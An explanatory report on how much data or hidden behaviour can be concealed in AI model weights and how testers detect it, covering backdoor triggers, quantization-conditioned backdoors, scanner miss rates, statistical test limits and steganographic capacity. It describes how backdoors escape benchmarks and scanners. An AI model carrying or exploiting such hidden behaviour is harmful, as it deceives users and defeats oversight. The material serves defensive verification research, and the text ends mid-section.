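# How much can be hidden in a model's weights without a detectable change in performance

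## What can be hidden in a model's weights, and who looks for it

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A program combines the weights with numbers that represent an input to produce a word, a label or an action. Large language models have billions of weights, and many of them can change without affecting any test score. This makes it possible to put things in the file that its recipient never asked for. Researchers have stored data in the weights, and they have trained models to behave in ways that ordinary tests don't trigger.

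In the summer of 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, examined GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June for anyone to download. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers. It used a version with weights stored as 8-bit numbers instead of the original 16-bit ones, because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its users. To check that the lower precision did not significantly reduce performance, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics, and got the same results as Z.ai.

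Matching scores are good evidence that a file works as advertised, but they are weak evidence about what else it contains. The rest of the assessment covers the model's capabilities, its resistance to hijacking and its readiness to refuse dangerous requests, but doesn't test for a backdoor, a behaviour that someone plants on purpose and can set off later. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for CAISI to help evaluate adversaries' AI systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

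Another part of the US government, the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, had been looking for years. In 2019 it announced its TrojAI programme to find backdoors, which it calls trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the training data, so they have to judge the model file itself.

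### Weights as numbers

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. The usual formats, according to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models, are 32-bit floating point (FP32), 16-bit floating point (FP16) and bfloat16 (BF16), which has become popular for large models. Floating point works like scientific notation: one bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give the order of magnitude, and the mantissa bits give the digits. BF16 has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, and *ZipCCL* (2026) gives its value as

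(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

FP32 has the same 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, while FP16 has 5 and 10.

Some bits of a weight matter far more than others. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the weight by a factor of 2^128, which would wreck most calculations, while flipping the last mantissa bit changes a BF16 weight by less than one per cent and an FP32 weight by roughly a ten-millionth. The low-order bits also have little pattern that an alteration could disturb. In the DeepSeek weights that *ENEC* analyses, the sign and mantissa bits together look almost random, with an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of 7.97 bits out of a possible 8, compared with only 2.58 for the 8 exponent bits.

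Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory to run. Four bits allow 16 values, which are the integers from −8 to 7 in the scheme that *QuantVLA* (2026) describes. The quantized file also stores a scale factor for each group of weights, and the program multiplies each integer by its scale factor to get an approximate weight. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weights 0.0171 and 0.0234 are both stored as the integer 2 and come back as 0.02, so the difference between them is lost. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that people who run models on their own machines typically use a quantized file, usually made by a third party, instead of the full-precision weights that the developer released.

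Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which adjusts the weights so that the model does better on that data. People use it to teach a model a specialism or a tone, or to remove its safeguards. Models with public weights are often modified this way and redistributed many times, across several jurisdictions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these long supply chains make it easier for a single participant to slip in harmful behaviour.

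### Payloads and hidden behaviours

Two different kinds of thing can be hidden in a model's weights. One is a payload, which is data that the model itself does not use and that a separate program must read out. Hiding a payload in normally trained weights is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message so that nobody notices it exists. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) studies this by overwriting the low-order bits of trained weights and measuring the model's accuracy. It also describes how an earlier team hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB copy of the image classifier AlexNet, which reduced performance by one per cent. None of the antivirus programs the team tried detected the malware. It did nothing while the classifier ran, and its only effect on the classifier was to make the weights slightly less exact.

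The other is a hidden behaviour, something the model does only under conditions that ordinary testing does not meet. It needs no separate program, because it runs as part of the model when the conditions are right. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm may have built the model so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount, guarantees approval, and it could then sell that service to applicants. The bank tests the model on a random sample of past applications and finds it accurate, but such a sample will almost never contain the rare input on which the model misbehaves. The tiny change is the trigger, the input or condition that sets off the backdoor.

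Hidden behaviours need not be deliberate. The consultancy Booz Allen asked several coding models to build the same administration tool, once for a generic user and once for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model, produced roughly 130 per cent more security flaws in the government version, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen called this a snapshot from one experiment and said its evidence did not show that the flaws were inserted deliberately. Whatever the cause, an ordinary coding benchmark that never mentions the customer would not have revealed the difference.

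Ordinary tests can detect some tampering. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Capability benchmarks catch sabotage fairly easily. Among forms of subversion, the paper ranks a systematic political slant as the least worrying, since standard evaluations can detect it. It ranks backdoors with a trigger phrase as more serious, and "secret loyalties", where a model pursues an attacker's interests across many situations without a specific trigger, as the most serious.

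Payloads and hidden behaviours have different limits. The size of a payload is limited by the number of weights and how many bits in each can change before the model's performance drops. A hidden behaviour must come from the same computation as everything else the model does, so it is limited by how much the model can learn alongside its intended task, which can't be determined by counting spare bits. A small change to the weights may be enough for a dangerous backdoor, even though a large payload may leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

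Stored data and backdoors also call for different tests. Querying a model cannot reveal a payload that the model never uses; at most it reveals the damage the payload did. Someone with the weights file can search its bits for signs of stored data, or overwrite the low-order bits with random ones, which destroys any data there without the need to find it. Agrawal and colleagues describe this countermeasure for images and concede that their own method for weights is not robust either. Overwriting those bits gives little assurance against a backdoor, because if the model's ordinary skills survive, a behaviour learned in the same way may well survive too. Quantizing the weights to four bits also erases data in the low-order bits, but researchers have built quantization-conditioned backdoors, which are inactive in the released weights and become active after quantization.

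### What a verifier has to work with

Auditors usually sort access to a model into levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as only sending queries and reading the answers, grey-box access as also seeing part of the internals, and white-box access as seeing all the weights, the architecture and the intermediate values that the model computes. It puts training data, logs and documentation in a separate class, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training record in white-box access, because its typical white-box investigator is a developer examining its own model. The narrower definition is more useful for someone who has downloaded a model, because they have all the weights but usually none of the training record.

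Queries alone are a poor way to look for backdoors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) attributes this to the vast space of possible inputs, which sampling cannot efficiently cover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment on a model with a backdoor that responds to people who write obsessively about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts with no prompt, and another model checked each for any connection with the backdoor. Only one had a connection, a question about a Harry Potter title, and even that question would not have set off the backdoor.

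Yet many recipients rely on queries. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that the typical defender has downloaded a model from a public repository and can only query it. This understates the defender's access, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can read them, but most downloaders probably lack the tools and skill to do more than query the model.

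A verifier who has the weights can search for a backdoor in two main ways, and the TrojAI teams tried both. Weight analysis means checking the weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. Trigger inversion means working backwards from the model to find an input that would activate a backdoor. It takes far more computation, and Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful method.

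A defender who has a reference model, meaning a trusted copy or ancestor of the suspect one, can look for differences in weights or behaviour and try to explain them, instead of judging the suspect model in isolation. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares behaviour using a common technique for speeding up language models, in which a small "draft" model proposes the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. If the operator takes the draft model from a public source and checks its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to confirm that nobody has altered it, the draft should not have learned the attacker's trigger. An unusual run of rejections is then a warning that the large model is behaving abnormally.

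The last resource is provenance, the record of where a model came from and what people did to it. This record can include the training data, the settings of each processing step and the signatures of those who released the files. A signature establishes who released a file, but a dishonest publisher can validly sign a backdoored one.

### False positives and misses

A test for hidden content can fail by flagging a clean model, which is a false positive, or by passing a model that hides something, which is a miss. Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* tries to get a model to reproduce fragments of the examples that implanted its backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models and 36 of 41 poisoned ones, a miss rate of about 12 per cent. The result on clean models is only weak evidence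 that false positives are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about one chance in twenty of flagging none of the 13.

Small false-positive rates matter when backdoors are rare. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor and a scanner wrongly flags one clean model in a hundred, scanning a thousand models will produce about ten false alarms and at most one true detection. The measured rate of misses applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the testers built. According to the same analysis of Microsoft's scanner, the tool may miss triggers that depend on context if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

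It is not always clear what should count as a false positive. The TrojAI teams found that models often acquire "natural" trojans from shortcuts in their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags one has found a real weakness, but the result is a false positive if the goal was to detect tampering.

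### What "how much" depends on

How much a set of weights can hide depends on how much performance loss the recipient tolerates. The AlexNet figure of 36.9 MB is for a loss of one per cent, and tolerating a larger loss leaves room for more. Recipients may tolerate more loss than they intend. For example, CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on its set of graduate-level science questions was 91.4 per cent, plus or minus 2 points, so a loss of one point would hardly stand out there.

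The answer also depends on the detector's access. Goldwasser and colleagues define one detector that can only query the model and another that receives its complete description, weights included, and a backdoor that escapes the first may be obvious to the second. (For certain kinds of model they proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that even the second must fail.)

How much can be hidden also depends on what happens to the file afterwards. Hidden content that must survive quantization or fine-tuning has to occupy sturdier parts of the model than the lowest bits, and those parts have less room. Watermarks, which developers put in a model to identify it and design to resist removal, suggest how hard survival can be. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which current watermarks became undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging with another model, or pruning, which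 deletes the less important weights. An attacker who knows that the recipient will run the file exactly as it arrives does not have to plan for any of these changes.

What the verifier can compare the weights with may matter most. Reese and colleagues observe that a large network with a simple task has "wiggle room", many weights that barely affect the task, and that the traces of a backdoor blend into the ordinary variation among them. Without a reference, a verifier has to judge whether such weights look normal, and a wide range of weights do. With the original weights and a full record of how someone quantized them, the verifier can repeat the quantization and compare the two files bit for bit. Liu and Tsai note that if an honest run can produce only one result, any mismatch implies tampering. Nothing added during quantization could then pass. A backdoor already in the original weights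 would always pass, because the honest procedure copies it too.

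## How small a change in behaviour a test can detect

A change in performance is undetectable if the test cannot distinguish it from chance, so whether a change is detectable depends on the test. For a model that scores about 80 per cent, a one-point drop is undetectable with 500 questions but clear with 50,000.

### Comparing two scores

A benchmark score is an average over a sample of questions, and another sample of equal difficulty would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a much larger pool. If a model answers a fraction a of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

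SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

For 80 per cent accuracy on 10,000 questions this is 0.4 points. If two models each answer their own random set of 10,000 questions, the two errors combine:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) ≈ 0.57 points

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a tester can call the scores different only if they are at least 1.96 standard errors, or 1.1 points, apart. Two equally good models would score at least that far apart by chance one time in twenty.

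The test would still miss a true loss of exactly 1.1 points about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. A loss must be about 1.6 points for the test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. Halving the threshold takes four times as many questions. Studies of hidden storage often accept a one per cent loss of accuracy, which is just below what this 10,000-question comparison can detect.

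Many benchmarks are much smaller. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two models near 50 per cent accuracy would have to differ by 11 percentage points for HumanEval to detect the difference.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Using another AI model to grade the answers adds error too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that in its safety and ideology applications the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small, because they left out the error from the choice of grading model and the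 wording of its instructions.

### Comparing answers question by question

Much of this noise cancels out if both models answer the same questions. A hard set of questions then lowers both scores, and only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models using McNemar's test, published in 1947.

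Let b be the number of questions that only the original model gets right, and c the number that only the modified model gets right. The loss of accuracy is (b − c)/n. If the two models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(f/n), where f = (b + c)/n

If two models are tested on 10,000 questions and disagree on 2 per cent of them, or 200, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 0.14 percentage points. The threshold for detecting a difference is 1.96 times that, or about 0.3 points. The difference is that large when one model is right on roughly 114 of the 200 questions and the other is right on the remaining 86.

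The threshold falls further if the models disagree less, but it never reaches zero. Five disagreements would all go the same way by chance one time in sixteen, which is too often to be significant. The test therefore can't detect a modification that changes the score on fewer than six questions, even if every change is for the worse.

Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.29 points in a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B over 20,282 questions. This is close to the smallest loss their method can detect. They ran three versions of the test and raised an alarm if any of them gave a p-value below 5 per cent. The three p-values were 2.5, 4.6 and 7.6 per cent. Another version of the same model lost 0.20 points and did not raise an alarm.

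A paired comparison requires the original model's answer to every question. A recipient who has only the developer's published score must compare averages, which is a weaker test.

### The noise floor

The same file can also give different answers to the same question. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and what other requests the machine is handling. If two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

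Kübler and colleagues measured the effect on 25,282 questions, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and always taking the model's most likely next word. They compared each variant with one baseline run:

| What changed | Questions whose score changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same command run again) | 1.3% | +0.02 points |
| Different model of graphics chip | 2.7% | +0.14 points |
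| Model quantized to 8 bits | 8.7% | +0.04 points |
| Original weights, attention calculated in 8 bits | 9.0% | −0.79 points |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 12.6% | −1.73 points |

A recipient who ran one unaltered file twice might therefore see about the same 2 per cent disagreement as in the worked example. The loss of 0.79 points is too large to be chance, but the weights were unaltered. The only change was that the software used less precise numbers for attention, the part of the calculation that relates each word to earlier ones. A significant drop in score is a reason to investigate but poor evidence of tampering.

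The choice of software can change a score by far more than that. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models in six programs with the same weights and hardware. On school mathematics problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.5 per cent in the reference program and 61.9 per cent in another, and 27 per cent of the answers differed between the two runs. Some of the differences in the study came from default settings that a user can correct. In six of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the highest and lowest scores were less than one point apart.

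A tester can detect smaller changes by reducing the variation between runs of the same model. If repeated runs of the original are identical, even one changed answer shows that something is different. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested two models that choose one option from a fixed list. Restarting the server program vLLM changed up to 22 of 2,400 decisions. The program llama.cpp, which handled one request at a time, gave bit-for-bit identical results after a restart. vLLM has a mode that fixes the order of the additions, but it ran at 0.55 times the normal speed in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026).

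That advantage disappears when the recipient expects a quantized file, because ordinary quantization also changes answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) called such changes "flips" and found that they could affect up to 13.6 per cent of answers, though accuracy usually moved by no more than two points. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that quantizing the larger of their models to four bits changed 1,000 of 31,275 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and 134 went from one wrong answer to another, so the score fell by only six questions. Someone who tampered with the quantized file could change a few dozen more answers without making either the score or the number of flips look unusual.

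Failing to find a difference is also weaker than showing that there is none. The 95 per cent interval for that model's change in accuracy ran from −0.20 to +0.16 points, so a loss of 0.5 points is very unlikely, but the test cannot rule out a loss of 0.1 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a sounder procedure. The tester first compares a model with itself to measure the noise. The tester also decides in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and accepts two models as equivalent only if the data rule out a larger one.

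### Detecting that a model has changed at all

Benchmark scores omit most of the information in a model's output. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models a single letter, "x", and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next words. They averaged ten repetitions to reduce noise and compared the result with the original model's. This method reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas a benchmark of 100 algebra questions detected deletions only when about one weight in sixteen was removed. The method could also detect a single step of fine-tuning.

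Many services do not reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) matched the performance of such methods using only the words that a model returns. They looked for prompts on which two next words were almost equally likely, since a very small change to the model can then change which word it returns. Ordinary monitoring is much less sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks in 2025, although they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

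These methods are most useful to someone who can only query a model, since a recipient who has the original weights can compare the two files directly. Both approaches can show that something changed but not whether the change is harmful, so they would flag a legitimate fine-tune as well as a backdoor.

### Behaviour on rare inputs

A backdoor can leave the benchmark score exactly where it was. Suppose that a fraction p of inputs sets off a hidden behaviour. The probability that n random tests include at least one such input is

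1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour appears on a fraction p of inputs, a tester needs about 3/p randomly chosen inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If p is one in a million, that means about 3 million tests. A benchmark of 10,000 questions would have a one per cent chance of including any input that triggers the behaviour.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model misbehaves on one such prompt in a thousand, it has a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520, and it would take 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. The calculation assumes that prompts are independent, but many test sets contain variations on a few templates. With 25 variations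 per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

If n independent tests find nothing, the tester can use the same formula to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the behaviour occurs on fewer than about 3/n of the inputs from that source. For AdvBench, that limit is about one in 174. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a failure rate below one in a billion this way would take about three billion runs.

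Random testing has almost no chance of finding a trigger that works like a password. A random 64-bit key has 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion. A tester would need about 55 billion billion random attempts for a 95 per cent chance of guessing it, which would take more than a million years at a million attempts per second. The search would take even longer if the tester didn't know the key's format or where to put it in the prompt.

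Measuring average scores more precisely is an even less efficient way to find rare behaviour. A fault on one input in a million can lower accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Because 1.3 per cent of scores change in an ordinary rerun, a paired test would need about 50 billion questions to distinguish that loss from chance. Three million questions would probably be enough to trigger the fault at least once, but the tester would still have to recognise it, which may be harder for a subtle security flaw in a long program than for a wrong multiple-choice answer.

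All these calculations depend on where the test inputs come from. A behaviour that occurs on one in a billion ordinary prompts can occur on every prompt that an attacker sends. Kaur points out that a clean result on one source of inputs puts no limit on how often the behaviour occurs on another, unless the tester can justify some link between them. With a deliberate backdoor, there is reason to expect the two sources to differ, because, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, a backdoored model can pass for an accurate one only if the inputs that activate the backdoor are vanishingly rare in the normal data.

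Testers can estimate the risk of some rare failures without having observed them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when the chance was tiny, and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method relies on a smooth progression from slightly risky prompts to very risky ones, and on test prompts that resemble those the model will receive in use. A backdoor with a secret key need not meet either condition, since a key with one wrong digit may have no effect.

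## What the theory of hidden messages says about capacity

The theory of steganography began with a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons posed in the 1980s. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, may exchange letters, but a warden reads every letter and will punish them at the first sign of a hidden message. Alice is the sender, Bob is the receiver, and the innocent letter is called the cover. A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden also alters them to garble any hidden message.

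With a trained model, the sender is whoever prepared the weights, and the receiver is whoever later runs the program that reads out the payload. The warden is whoever is given the file and has to judge it. A warden who only tests the weights is passive, while one who quantizes or fine-tunes them before use is active, even if they never suspected a message.

The theory usually assumes that the warden knows the hiding method and lacks only a secret key that the sender and receiver share, so its results don't depend on keeping the method secret.

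### Cachin's measure of detectability

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a choice between two explanations of the same object. Let P_C be the probability distribution of untouched covers, and P_S the distribution of covers that contain a message. The difference between them is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

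D = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x)/P_S(x))

The sum runs over every possible object x. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the warden can do no better than guess. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure. The larger D is, the more evidence each object gives the warden.

The warden can flag an innocent cover, with probability α, or miss a hidden message, with probability β. Cachin showed that every possible test must satisfy

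α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ D

If the warden never flags an innocent cover, the miss rate is at least 2^(−D), or 93 per cent for D = 0.1 bits. A warden who accepts 5 per cent false positives still misses at least about 83 per cent of the messages. The bound also applies to tests that nobody has invented yet, which experiments with existing scanners cannot cover.

Evidence adds up over independent covers. If D is 0.1 bits for each cover, it is 10 bits for a hundred, and the lowest possible miss rate for a warden who makes no false accusations falls from 93 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

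For long sequences, Cachin divided D by the number of elements. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, object that this average can shrink to zero while the total keeps growing. If the total were √n bits for a cover of n elements, a million elements would give an average of only 0.001 bits each but a total of 1,000 bits, and the warden would almost never be wrong. A model can have billions of weights, so a tiny average difference does not prove that the sender is safe.

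Cachin also warned that the results are only as good as the model of the covers. A message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, looks exactly like random bits. It is therefore perfectly secure if the cover consists of random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. The low-order bits of a model's weights look almost random, but over billions of weights, the security of a message hidden in them would depend on exactly how far they are from random.

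### When capacity grows in proportion to the cover

A sender who knows the cover distribution exactly can produce covers that no test can distinguish from real ones. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, explain this with data compression. An ideal compressor turns typical covers into random-looking bits, so running it backwards turns an encrypted message into a typical cover. The receiver compresses the cover to recover the message.

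An older method requires a large supply of natural covers but no knowledge of their distribution. The sender and receiver agree on a hash function, which reduces any cover to a short string of bits, and the sender searches for a cover whose hash equals the message. The cover is genuine, so there is nothing to detect, but each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts. A 10-bit message takes about a thousand attempts and a 20-bit message about a million.

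Wang and Moulin proved that perfect security doesn't have to be so slow if the elements of the cover are independent draws from one known distribution. Their construction starts with a watermarking code that keeps the frequency of each value unchanged. It then uses a secret key to shuffle the positions at random, which hides any remaining pattern in the order of the values. The altered covers have exactly the same distribution as untouched ones.

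With this construction, the sender can hide a fixed number of bits per element, so a cover twice as long holds twice as much without making detection easier. Requiring perfect security can reduce the number of bits per element, but it doesn't for some covers, such as a sequence of fair coin flips.

### The square root law

If the sender's knowledge of the covers is even slightly wrong, each alteration leaves a small trace, and the traces add up. Barni and colleagues write that nobody knows the statistics of digital media perfectly, so every practical scheme is imperfect. Under the square root law, a sender who uses n images with such a scheme must keep the payload proportional to √n, or the warden will almost certainly detect it.

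The reason, as with test scores, is that chance variation grows more slowly than the sample. Suppose a feature normally occurs in half of the cover's elements, and hiding data makes it slightly more common. By chance alone, the count typically varies by about 500 in a million elements and by about 5,000 in 100 million. A cover 100 times larger therefore gives the sender only 10 times as much random variation to hide in.

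If the law held for weights, a model with a hundred times more weights could safely hold ten times more payload, and the payload's share of the file would fall tenfold. For example, if a million weights could safely hold 10,000 bits, or one bit per hundred weights, then 100 million weights could safely hold 100,000 bits, or one per thousand.

The exact law allows a slightly larger payload. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) notes that altering about √n elements can convey about √n log n bits if nothing corrupts the cover on its way to the receiver. The log n factor arises because the choice of which elements to alter can also carry information. With it, going from a million to 100 million elements would multiply the payload by about 13 instead of 10.

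*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports tests of three methods of hiding data in images against four detection methods. With payloads and images of various sizes, the results closely matched a square root law.

The law gives only the rate of growth, however. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) writes the safe payload per pixel, for an image of n pixels, as

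k × log(n)/√n

where k is a constant. The paper warns that the law is not usable as it stands, because an image with a lot of texture hides a message much better than a smooth one of the same size. Someone who wants to know how many bits a particular file could conceal needs the value of k, which the law does not supply.

### Which assumptions are realistic

Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, advise taking the proofs of the square root law "with a pinch of salt", because other respectable models allow the payload to grow in proportion to the cover. They attribute the conflict to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

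Their own work shows that the amount a sender can hide depends on what the warden knows about the noise. They studied a sender using a noisy channel, where the warden hears the signal less clearly than the receiver does. If everyone knows the exact noise level, the amount that can be hidden grows with the square root of the transmission's length. If the warden knows only a range of possible noise levels, it can grow in proportion to the transmission's length, because the disturbance from a message could equally be ordinary noise.

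Sobers and colleagues report a later result that the warden can remove this advantage and restore the square root limit by measuring the noise during quiet periods. They then show that the sender can regain the advantage if a jammer keeps changing the noise level, because earlier measurements no longer help the warden.

Craver and Yu proved that a sender can escape the square root law by choosing carefully which parts of the cover to overwrite, even if the warden knows the distribution exactly.

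Barni and colleagues have the stronger case for photographs, since nobody can specify the probability of every possible scene. Their argument applies less obviously to weights, because the sender may have trained the model and so produced the cover. But Wang and Moulin's proof requires knowing how likely each possible result of training is, and a sender can run a training program without knowing that.

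Capacity also depends on the test the warden uses. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) defines it as a property of the channel and the detector together. In one example, the detector flags any string of bits in which more than half are ones. It passes 11 of the 16 possible four-bit strings, so a sender who knows the test can still choose among 11 messages, which is about 3.5 bits out of 4. For strings of any odd length it passes exactly half, so the sender loses only one bit by evading it, however long the string is. Evidence that a payload escapes one scanner may be a poor guide to whether it would escape a better one.

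### The first watermarks in weights

The owner of a watermark may announce that it exists, so hiding it matters less than preserving it. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) describes three conflicting aims: a long message, little loss of performance, and robustness to changes. For example, spreading each bit over more weights makes it more robust but leaves room for fewer bits.

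In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to watermark a neural network. They trained a small image classifier to recognise pictures while keeping its weights in a pattern that encodes a message. To read one bit, the owner multiplies the weights in one layer by secret random numbers, adds the results and checks whether the sum is positive or negative.

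A 256-bit watermark added during training did no measurable harm to an image classifier, which got 7.97 per cent of test pictures wrong, compared with 8.04 per cent for one without a watermark. Writing the message into a finished model worked much less well, because the error rate reached 10.57 per cent before the whole message was readable. The paper's explanation is that a large network has many solutions of about the same quality, and training can steer it towards one that also carries the message.

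They then tried messages of up to 2,048 bits in layers with 576, 1,152 and 2,304 host weights. When a message had more bits than the layer had host weights, either the classifier's error rate or the embedding loss, a measure of how poorly the weights fit the message, became high. For example, the error rate was 8.93 per cent with 2,048 bits in 1,152 host weights. They concluded that a message should have fewer bits than the layer has host weights, and described this as a limitation of their method.

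Later results show that one bit per host weight is not a hard limit. Li, Wang and Barni report error-free messages of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 bits in the same three layers. In the two smaller layers, doubling the length again made more than a quarter of the bits unreadable. They do not report a longer message for the largest layer. Messages can exceed one bit per host weight because each bit determines only the sign of a sum, and many combinations of weights give the same sign.

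"Host weight" is also a misleading unit here, because each one is an average over many of the layer's actual weights. The smallest layer has 36,864 actual weights, so 1,024 bits amount to one bit per 36 weights. The figures therefore describe one way of reading a message from a model and are little help in estimating the most that a file can store, which researchers have measured by other methods.

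A message extracted from a model's weights is weak evidence that someone hid it there, or of the model's origin, unless the key was fixed in advance. According to *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), an attacker can compute a false key that makes the 2017 method extract any chosen message from unaltered weights.

### Watermark capacity as a game

The capacity of a watermark depends on a contest between two parties. The embedder writes a message into the weights, and the remover then looks for the change that destroys most of it without spoiling the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, turn this into a definition:

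C(δ, L) = min over θ of [ max over p(m) of I(m; m̂) ], subject to E(M + θ) ≥ E(M) − δ

Here m is a message of L bits, and m̂ is what the owner reads after the attack. The mutual information I(m; m̂) is the number of bits of information m̂ contains about m, and the embedder chooses the message distribution p(m) that maximizes it. M is the watermarked model, θ is the remover's change to its weights, and E measures performance. C(δ, L) is the least information that survives any modification that lowers performance by at most δ. It falls as δ rises, since a remover who tolerates more damage can choose from more modifications.

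Nobody can try every possible modification, so the paper gives a bound based on errors in the message. If ε is the largest fraction of bits that the remover can flip within the allowed loss, then

C(δ, L) ≤ L(1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

For a message of 1,024 bits, the bound is about 544 bits if 10 per cent of the bits are wrong, 193 bits if 25 per cent are wrong, and zero if half are wrong. Ten per cent is only about 102 wrong bits, but the owner doesn't know which ones they are, so has to devote almost half of the message to error correction.

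The calculation treats each bit as a separate channel, with errors in unpredictable positions. More information would survive if the owner knew which bits were damaged. For example, erasing a quarter of the bits in known positions would leave 768 bits of information.

An experiment measures only the damage from the attacks researchers try. A better attack might flip more bits, so the measured capacity may be too high. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) makes the same point formally. A watermark is removable if any network behaves identically on all normal inputs but lacks the mark, and a failed attack rules out only one candidate network.

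This uncertainty is bad for an owner, who wants a guarantee that the mark will survive. It matters less to a recipient who wants to destroy a payload, since one successful attack is enough. But the recipient would have to know the sender's hiding method to tell whether the attack had succeeded.

### What the measurements found

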